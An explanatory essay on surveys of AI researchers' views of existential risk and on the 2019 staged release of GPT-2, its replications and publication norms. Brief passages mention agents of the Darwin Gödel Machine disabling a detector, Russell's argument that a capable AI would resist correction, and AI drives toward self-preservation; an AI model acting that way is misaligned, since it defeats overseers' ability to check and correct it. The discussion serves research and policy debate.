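In September and October 2019, a team led by the political scientist Baobao Zhang emailed a survey to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports that 59% agreed that research institutions, including universities, "should practice pre-publication review" of work that might do harm, though only 20% agreed strongly. Such review meant a serious, informed discussion of the ethics of publishing.

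Supporting review in this sense did not commit anyone to withholding a paper. In the more demanding questions about sharing, each respondent saw three of seven parts of a research project and said how openly scientists should share each one, on a scale from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". For a high-level description of the methods, 84% chose the top of the scale, compared with 22% for the trained model. Code and training data fell in between. Researchers in universities and industry did not differ significantly.

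The norm of openness is therefore strongest for ideas and weakest for finished models. This makes sense if the main danger is that somebody downloads a model and misuses it. But it does little to address what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, the risk that spreading an idea will itself lead to harm, and most university groups produce methods. A reviewer who found a method too dangerous to describe would be asking its inventors to break a rule that most of their colleagues think has no exceptions.

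In the same survey, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, but Zhang and colleagues defined safety broadly, to include making systems more robust. When rating problems that companies and governments should manage over the next ten years, respondents gave less weight to aligning AI with human values than the American public had in a 2018 poll.

### Estimates of extinction

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the last two rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they invited people who had published in any of six leading conferences and journals the year before, and offered them $50. They reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses (15%).

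In one question, respondents assumed that machines would some day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answer for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%, with 58% of respondents giving this outcome at least 5%. Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least 5% to an extremely bad one.

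Each respondent also answered one of three questions that did not ask them to suppose anything. The broadest asked for the probability that AI advances would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. The share giving at least 10% was 41% when the question covered only the next 100 years, and 51% when it specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI. It is odd that the 51% is higher than the 47%, because an outcome cannot be more likely to happen from one particular cause than from any cause. Different people answered each version, and the four-point gap could be chance (p ≈ 0.09), but naming a cause may also have made the outcome easier to imagine.

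No newer survey round has replaced these figures. Grace told AlexChalk, who had written the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon, but AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by January 2026. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the same question and still compared their answers with those researchers gave in 2023.

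### Why so few call it their main worry

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The question was open-ended, and the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam, October 2025) gives the results but no response rate. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%, behind hype about AI (5.1%), and its share was about the same in universities and industry.

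Both results could be true of the same people. If 100 researchers each thought that AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction and was certain to spread misinformation, all 100 would count among those who give extinction at least a 5% chance. But if each named the harm they were sure of as their main worry, none would name extinction. The AI Impacts respondents show a similar pattern. Grace and colleagues gave some of them a list of eleven worrying scenarios, and false information was the one that the largest share, 86%, thought deserved substantial or extreme concern.

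The ranking in the UCL survey also depends on how the team grouped the answers. Adding "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) to existential risk would give up to 8.4%, enough for fourth place. But some of the alignment answers concerned present systems. Merging the categories for bad or careless use would give nearly 25%. However the answers are grouped, these researchers worried more about what people will do with AI than about AI escaping control.

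This does not fully explain the gap. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than misinformation is likely to cause. Anyone who believed that figure and ranked dangers by expected deaths would put extinction first. Some researchers may think the danger is too distant to worry about now, or that they can do nothing about it. Others may have written 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of improbable events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but it would be unwise to treat their 5% as a measurement.

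Another AI Impacts question summarised Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced machine will give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. Fifty-four percent of respondents called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and most thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. A researcher can therefore accept the argument and still leave the problem to somebody else, as many of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees did with governance.

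### What counts as a catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous responses. Each expert assessed up to 24 kinds of risk, covering only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Assuming no new precautions, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. That average fell to 12% when the experts assumed that governments and companies would take cost-effective precautions.

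These estimates look far more alarming than those of AI Impacts, but they are for a milder event. A catastrophe was defined as more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina cost about $125 billion, so a cyberattack that did as much damage would qualify.

The effect of the threshold is clearest when the same people estimate the risk at two different thresholds. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026 the panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median for an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity was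 5% if AI progressed rapidly and 1% if it progressed slowly.

| Who answered | Outcome | Period and assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No time limit | 5% (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | More than 10% of people killed | By 2050, rapid progress | 5% (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | 62% (median) |
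| Delphi experts, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar harm | Five years, dangerous capabilities, no new precautions | 21.5% (mean) |

The Delphi experts were also a different kind of sample. To take part, they needed either at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory or policy institute, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Some nominated themselves. Of the 826 people invited through channels that Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. They warn that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Their main results combine academics with people from industry, government and civil society. The study is good evidence of what people who work on AI risk believe, but it provides little evidence about the average computer science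 professor.

### Who answers, and why Thomas Dietterich refused

The AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15%, so the people who did not reply could in principle have changed its results substantially. Among those who did reply, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. That share would have been 9% if everyone who did not reply had given it a lower chance, and 94% if they had all given it at least 5%.

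Neither extreme is likely. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, and the $50 gave people without strong opinions a reason to take part. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of machines smarter than people, so enthusiasts for the subject did not dominate. Researchers in industry and those with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to reply, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the estimates. There could also be bias in the other direction, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

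Comparing citations and job titles cannot identify everyone who stayed out of a survey because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the 2023 questions and declined to answer, for reasons he gave in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He said many questions took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that asking about extinction this way promotes the idea that AI threatens it. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts, so almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. He also thought the survey focused on how much to worry, when the field needed careful analysis of each risk and policies to reduce it. In his view, most respondents had not done such an analysis,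 and nobody asked them to justify their numbers.

Dietterich is familiar with the arguments. In 2015 he and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft published an article on concerns about AI, including the fear of losing control of it. His refusal reflects carefully thought-out disagreement, at least about what a survey can show.

The assumption about future machines that he objects to does not seem to have inflated the estimates. On the three extinction questions, which did not include it, 41% to 51% of people gave at least 10%, compared with 38% on the question that did. Refusals like his also seem too few to overturn the result. Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. If all of them were sceptics who would have given less than 5%, the 58% would fall to 49%. His complaint about the missing analysis is harder to answer. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are not expert forecasters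 and that small changes of wording moved many answers. The respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better than people by 2047, but did not give them the same chance of doing every job better until 2116.

Dietterich's doubt about general AI was common among his colleagues. In March 2025, AAAI's presidential panel on the future of AI research published a survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. Of those who answered, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% preferred to prioritize designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. Yet 70% opposed halting AGI research until there was a way to control AGI fully. Some of them may have seen little reason to ban an approach they expected to fail, though AI's progress since then has weakened that reason.

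None of these surveys gives good reason to think academics are less worried than researchers in industry. Apart from the UCL result, Grace and colleagues found that most characteristics of their respondents were not significantly associated with how good or bad they expected advanced AI to be. If academic norms or the tenure system were a major cause of indifference to catastrophe, one might expect academics to be less worried. But most industry researchers trained at universities and still publish at academic conferences, so they may have the same attitudes for the same reasons.

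### Do sceptics know the arguments?

A popular explanation for scepticism is that researchers have not come across the case for concern. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* with a survey of 111 people, about two thirds of them academics. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, and about 10% responded. The sample also included doctoral students, some of Field's own contacts and researchers from an AI safety fellowship.

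Respondents rated how well they knew several terms from the AI safety literature. One was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with very different goals to adopt the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of it or knew only the name, and the share among academics was 70%. Respondents also rated nine statements. Most (77%) agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% thought that such risks were generally overstated. Academics were slightly less likely than industry researchers to think the risks were overstated, but only 18 respondents were from industry, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

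Respondents who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

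The correlations are too weak to support that conclusion. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. It correlated at only 0.09 with thinking that researchers should be concerned. Even the −0.23 could result from the makeup of the sample. About one respondent in eleven was a safety researcher, and this group on average disagreed strongly that the risks are overstated. If they also knew the term well, as one would expect, then by a rough calculation their presence alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's answers.

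Researchers can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. In Field's survey, 51% of respondents agreed that advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts, but only 37% knew more than the name "instrumental convergence". Similarly, 43% were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", a textbook name for fitting a model to its training data, though most of them must have done this many times.

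A correlation also doesn't show that reading about AI risk makes people worry about it. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and a taste for philosophical argument could lead someone both to read this literature and to be persuaded by it. The same problem affects Grace and colleagues' finding that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates of it, and Zhang and colleagues' finding that people familiar with AI safety were more likely to support pre-publication review.

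An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people read. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts: Russell's account of the alignment problem, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that did not mention general AI. People became slightly more worried on average, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is evidence that a few pages are not enough to convert sceptics. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect.

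In early 2022 Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers at much greater length than a survey allows, presenting the standard arguments for existential risk and asking what they thought. In a later analysis of 97 of these interviews, Maheen Shermohammed and Gates found the researchers fairly evenly split on whether the main arguments were sound. Some who rejected them said that engineers would solve the problem in the normal course of development or catch dangerous behaviour in testing. Others said that nobody would give a powerful system a badly chosen objective, or that society already copes with people who have conflicting goals.

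The researchers gave these reasons just after hearing the case against them. When Gates followed up five or six months later, about half of those who replied said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. If their answers are accurate, unfamiliarity with the arguments had been holding some researchers back. But there was no comparison group, and some may have told the interviewer that the conversation mattered out of politeness.

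*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports matched survey responses from 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him and raised counterarguments. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% before the event to about 70% after it. Of the 15 respondents who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

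This only partly fits the unfamiliarity explanation. Newcomers' views shifted most, but before the event, people who knew the subject well gave estimates no higher than people who didn't, and afterwards the newcomers were more worried. The survey may simply have measured persuasion, since newcomers have fewer settled opinions and an eloquent sceptic might have moved them just as far the other way. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report more concern after the talk.

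Long exposure to the arguments about AI risk does not reliably produce agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records, to spend weeks reading and debating. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' stayed at about 0.1%. Yann LeCun of New York University, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, knows their arguments about the risk well and puts the probability of an AI catastrophe below 1%. Bengio himself ignored such arguments for years. Unfamiliarity probably explains some researchers' lack of interest, but it can't be the only reason.

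### Too speculative for science

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey. He told Scientific American that the survey "emphasizes baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism, and that it was vague about what the imagined AI could do and when. One of Field's respondents, after reading a forecast based on trends in computing power, complained that anyone with a scientific brain knows trends cannot predict the future. Another found the text to be dramatic storytelling without evidence.

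Academics who object to giving such estimates are following the norm of organised scepticism, and they have good grounds. Nobody has observed the kind of machine in question, so there is no frequency on which to base a probability, and averaging a thousand guesses still produces a guess. Experts in many fields have a poor record of long-range forecasting. A scientist who would reject a paper for extrapolating so far beyond its data can reasonably refuse to extrapolate that far in a survey.

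The sceptics are forecasting too. Anyone who acts as if the risk were negligible is relying on a low probability, which has no more experimental support than a high one. Researchers have also underestimated AI. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem. In October 2026 OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results by AI. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites a *Le Monde* headline in which a researcher says the company has "annihilated" their field.

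Progress in mathematics does not show that AI will kill anyone, so it is fair to ask how that could happen. Russell argues that a capable machine with a badly chosen objective would resist correction, because correction would interfere with that objective. Researchers can test parts of this argument on a small scale, as when the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents disabled a detector. Sceptics can accept such results and still say that the step from a cheating program to the end of humanity is speculation. They would be right that no experiment has covered that step, but an experiment that did would be the catastrophe itself, so waiting for full evidence means taking the risk, whatever its size.

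Readers can reasonably give published probabilities little weight because of this objection, but it doesn't imply that scientists should avoid the subject. Dietterich himself proposed funding careful research on each risk and benefit, which would give the sceptics better evidence to judge.

### A distraction from present harms

Van Erven also called talk of extinction a "smokescreen" that draws attention away from more urgent problems. Someone can hold this objection about priorities while giving extinction a 5% chance. AI systems already discriminate, invade privacy and change people's jobs, and the people they harm can be identified and helped now. Critics add that talk of extinction benefits AI companies, because warnings about all-powerful future machines advertise their products and make present failings look small. Some also distrust the funding of AI Impacts, which has received money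 from organisations linked to effective altruism. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied the movement, told Scientific American that more and more people were reconsidering its influence over the AI industry and its regulation.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the AI Impacts sample left out the main conferences on AI ethics. People who publish there study present harms, so leaving them out excludes many of the researchers most likely to make this objection.

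Grace replied that researchers' views on extinction deserve at least one survey, though not to the exclusion of everything else. Her survey also asked about discrimination, inequality and misinformation. She said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI extinction risk.

Some evidence suggests that warnings about existential risk do not distract the public from AI's present harms. In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

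The experiments did not test money or researchers' time, which are more limited. A grant for studying extinction leaves less money for studying biased hiring software, unless the donor would never have funded that work. Across AI research, this competition has been small because so few papers concerned safety of any kind. A department that wanted more work on present harms could have moved people from research on making AI more capable, which had far more researchers.

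The objection is stronger against some uses of the subject than against studying it. If a company cites the distant danger to avoid rules on privacy, critics are right to say so. But a professor who accepts a real chance of extinction and works on discrimination instead has chosen where to be useful. Surveys that measure only how worried people are cannot distinguish this professor from one who has never thought about extinction.

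## GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but declined to release the full model. By that autumn, when the machine learning researchers surveyed ranked sharing methods well above sharing trained models, their field had been arguing about GPT-2 for more than half a year. Hardly anyone thought it could cause a catastrophe, and the main fears were propaganda and spam. But the episode was an early test of whether AI researchers would accept a hazard norm, and several people at universities had to decide whether to follow that norm.

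### Four releases in nine months

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue in coherent prose for a page or more, though it usually needed a few tries. It also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical ones.

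On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a technical paper, the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, and code for generating text with it. It withheld the three larger versions, the training code and the training data. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI knew that some laboratories could reproduce the model, but it hoped to keep their number small at first and give researchers time to discuss the problem. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

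In February 2019, OpenAI had not yet announced a staged release and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review describes the staged release as a change of position in May.

| 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of text from all four versions |
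| August | 774 million | 50% | Report on the release, model contract for sharing with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Meanwhile OpenAI shared the full model with research groups at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. In August OpenAI said that a finding by one of these partners, or misuse of the version it had just released, could still change its plans. But to study the full model, the partners had to agree to get OpenAI's approval before publishing their results, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's own report by Irene Solaiman and colleagues.

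### What academics objected to

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics who work on language processing had reacted mostly negatively. Howard co-founded the research and teaching group fast.ai and had helped develop some of the methods behind such models. Many academics thought GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get publicity. Packt Hub collected some of their tweets. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at the California Institute of Technology who also worked at Nvidia, told OpenAI that it was doing the "opposite of open" by spreading fear and preventing replication. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech thought the work was good, but said that withholding it exaggerated its importance and let OpenAI talk about saving the world.

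GPT-2 contained no great new idea. It was mostly a larger version of a model that OpenAI had published months before, with about ten times the parameters and data. But a model's danger depends on what people can do with it, which Howard thought the academics had missed. Academic publishing in the field rewards technical novelty, so researchers had learned to ask what was new about a system. Novelty is a poor guide to risk when developers make systems more capable mainly by making them bigger.

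The complaint about publicity is harder to settle. OpenAI got a great deal of attention, and it demonstrated the full model to journalists while most researchers had only the smallest one. But it had written in its charter nearly a year earlier that safety concerns would reduce what it published. It could have been worried about the model and also welcomed the attention.

The objection about replication rests on Merton's norm of organised scepticism. Without the full model, other scientists could not check OpenAI's results or look for biases in the model's text. This was a real drawback, though OpenAI had shared its methods, the part of a project that most researchers in the 2019 survey felt obliged to share.

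Howard also worried about who would lose access. He estimated that renting enough computers to train the model in a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Someone with eight graphics processors could do it in ten months for about $20,000. A government running a propaganda campaign could easily pay this, but many small organisations that might have helped to build defences could not. Even so, Howard welcomed the delay of a couple of months, because people had ignored earlier warnings about such models until OpenAI showed what one could do. He concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

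Even if GPT-2 was fairly harmless, defenders of OpenAI could argue that researchers should practise caution on it, so that they would have the habit by the time a dangerous model arrived. OpenAI said that AI researchers would eventually have to deal with publication norms, and The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that weighing a model's possible misuse was the only sustainable way to do AI research. However, practice can look like a false alarm. People know that a fire drill is a drill, but much of the press reported that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. If nothing bad happens after such a warning, the next one may be less credible.

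### Grover and the case for release

In May 2019 researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model built to write fake news. It could write an article from a headline, and readers found its propaganda more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. The team wanted to study the threat before anyone exploited it. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that Grover was also the best detector of its own articles, distinguishing them from human-written news with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors. They concluded that researchers should release strong generators to the public.

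Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student who led the work, gave further reasons for releasing the model in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. Grover's articles were not good enough to do much damage, since propagandists need text that stays on message and getting it from Grover would take a lot of human labour. The largest version cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could build something bigger. Researchers also needed the model itself to study attacks properly.

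The team was more cautious in practice than this argument suggests. It published the code and the smaller versions, but at first shared the largest only with researchers who applied, more than 30 teams in all. It released that version to everyone several months later, as Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) recount in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Zellers disliked checking every applicant, partly because it took time and his team had made up the rules on its own.

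OpenAI's later work weakens the claim that good detection requires a released generator. OpenAI trained RoBERTa, a separate language model from Facebook, on samples of GPT-2's text, and the resulting detector identified text from the full GPT-2 model about 95% of the time. A developer can therefore help others build detectors by publishing samples, as OpenAI did in May, while keeping the generator private. Zellers's partial answer is that an attacker can retrain a generator on new material, which makes its text harder to detect, and outsiders cannot study that without the model.

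### Connor Leahy changes his mind

Connor Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich when he set out to copy the full GPT-2. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on it, mostly in April and May. Google gave him free computing power through a programme for researchers. In June he announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release the model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. He had already released a copy that was smaller than the full GPT-2 but slightly larger than anything OpenAI had made public.

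He also published a long essay defending the plan and asked for counterarguments. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post that quotes Leahy's later announcement of the same title at length, describes what followed. Three OpenAI researchers talked with him for an hour about the model's dangers, but he still intended to release it. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Leahy still stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2, but he now thought that somebody would one day build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed accepted safety norms before then. A week after his first essay, he announced that he would not release the model.

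Leahy thought the main obstacle to such norms was the pressure to publish quickly. "Your career can depend on being the first to publish a result," he wrote, and he wanted colleagues to stop penalising people who delayed a release for safety reasons, even when their fears turned out to be wrong. New assistant professors face the same pressure, although Leahy, as an undergraduate, had little academic position to lose.

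The sacrifice turned out to be small. In his *Addendum*, Leahy admitted that he had made beginner's mistakes in testing the model and that it was much weaker than OpenAI's. The tests measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so a lower score is better. On one test GPT-2 scored 8.6 and Leahy's model scored 109. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest version of GPT-2, though he thought somebody could use it as a shortcut to building a better one.

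One commenter on the forum therefore suggested that he had chosen the option that brought him more status, since releasing a failed model would have impressed nobody. Another replied that if flattery could have swayed him, it would have done so earlier, during his hour with OpenAI. Leahy agreed that his decision was largely symbolic. Still, his reasons are unusually well documented, and they fit neither unfamiliarity with the arguments nor simple careerism. He knew the case against release and rejected it for GPT-2, but an argument about the precedent he would set persuaded him to withhold his model.

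### Two master's students at Brown

In August, within days of OpenAI's third release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own full-sized copy of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2* described them as master's students with no experience of language modelling. Two Brown professors, Ellie Pavlick and Stefanie Tellex, were co-authors. The computing would have cost about $50,000, close to Howard's estimate, but Google provided it. The copy performed about as well as the original on most tests, and anyone could download it or try it on a web page.

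The students argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and they had shown that it wasn't. They reasoned that if two beginners could copy it, many others could too, and the public might as well have the model to build defences with. They said they had tried several times, without success, to contact OpenAI's researchers about technical details.

Their result is good evidence that replication was feasible, but it makes replication look slightly easier than it was, because they adapted Grover's published code and kept most of its settings. Leahy, who worked without that code and had at least as much hardware as OpenAI, produced a poor copy. The Grover team had released its code partly because replication was easy, and the release made the next replication easier.

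Other groups had held back. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a full-size model. The restraint lasted until one group disagreed, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. OpenAI finished its own release about ten weeks later. Larger language models were public by then, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give researchers an example of a complete staged release.

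The students benefited from their work. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that OpenWebText, their copy of GPT-2's training data, was still getting close to 500,000 downloads a month in 2023. By then Gokaslan was a doctoral student at Cornell and Cohen at the University of Texas at Austin. The article credits them with being among the first to "sidestep" OpenAI. They may have earned their places for other reasons, and a dataset of web pages has many uses besides GPT-2. But a widely used dataset helps a student's academic career more than a model the student decides not to release, which does not appear on any list of publications.

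### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's partners at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions of GPT-2 out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, a version twice that size scored 6.72, and the full model, twice as large again, scored 6.91. OpenAI said that the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model.

That is sensible, but a developer who looks only at the latest step can release a long series of models without ever considering the total change. A credibility score for one article also doesn't measure quantity, which was part of what OpenAI originally feared. A propagandist gains a lot from a machine that writes mediocre articles if it writes ten thousand times as many as an employee could. In an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from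 the *New York Times*, but a person had first picked out some of the better samples.

Detection was less reassuring, because when most text is genuine, even a detector that is right 95% of the time can flag more real articles than fake ones. Suppose a website carries a million articles, of which 1% are machine-written, and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes but also flags 49,500 real articles, so about five out of six flagged articles are real. At 99.9% accuracy, about one in eleven flagged articles would be real. OpenAI thought that a detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, and recommended combining detection with human judgement and information about who had posted the text.

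The Middlebury group showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism or anarchism. OpenAI also watched for such misuse. By November it had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code and no actual cases. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse" and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

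The absence of observed misuse is stronger evidence the more likely OpenAI was to notice misuse. Suppose there was an even chance that somebody had run a GPT-2 propaganda campaign that year. If OpenAI had a 90% chance of spotting such a campaign, seeing nothing lowers the chance that there was one to 9%. If OpenAI had only a 20% chance of spotting it, the chance falls only to 44%. The second case seems more realistic, because the most convincing text is the hardest to notice. In late October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to submit 1,001 fake public comments on an Idaho health care proposal to a federal website, which accepted them. Weiss did it as an experiment and withdrew the comments, but somebody with worse intentions could have kept quiet.

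The monitoring also covered mainly the smaller models, since the full-sized model had been public for only about ten weeks before November, in the Brown version. The monitoring is decent evidence that GPT-2 did not set off an immediate wave of abuse, but it cannot show whether the staged release prevented one or whether there was never much danger. It also does not apply to more capable models, which OpenAI expected people to misuse more.

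### When publication helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a more systematic way to think about such decisions. Publishing research can help people who want to misuse it and people who want to stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe list the factors that determine which group gains more, and call the result the offence-defence balance of the knowledge. They consider deliberate misuse and leave out the general benefits of open science, so this balance is only one consideration in deciding whether to publish.

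Attackers gain less from a publication if they would have got the knowledge anyway. A government agency could have trained its own GPT-2, but a small-time spammer probably could not. Shevlane and Dafoe say that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but not to produce it. Who is in the zone depends on what the researcher publishes, because a paper mainly helps experts who lacked the idea, while a trained model helps people who lacked the money to train one. For GPT-2's weights, the zone included anyone who could run a downloaded program but could not afford the $50,000 of computing needed to train the model.

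Researchers often add that some other group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument, although it seems similar to the argument that propagandists could do the work themselves. If every group relies on it, every group publishes, and each can truthfully say that it made no difference. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. By that standard, the Brown students could cite what propagandists could do themselves, but not what other academics were about to release.

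Attackers must also be able to use what they obtain. GPT-2 was easy to use, since a website let anyone type in an opening and read the continuation. But it was hard to steer, and a propaganda campaign also needs accounts, readers and somebody to choose the good samples. Some people took these limits as proof that GPT-2 was safe. Grover and a Salesforce model soon made generated text easier to direct, so Shevlane and Dafoe advise judging a whole line of research by what it is likely to lead to.

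Publication helps defenders partly by warning them, and OpenAI gave that warning in February without releasing the full model. The defenders best placed to act were companies such as Facebook, whose large AI teams could have built a similar model themselves. Smaller research groups gained more from releases, however, and an open model attracts more people to work on solutions than four partnerships can.

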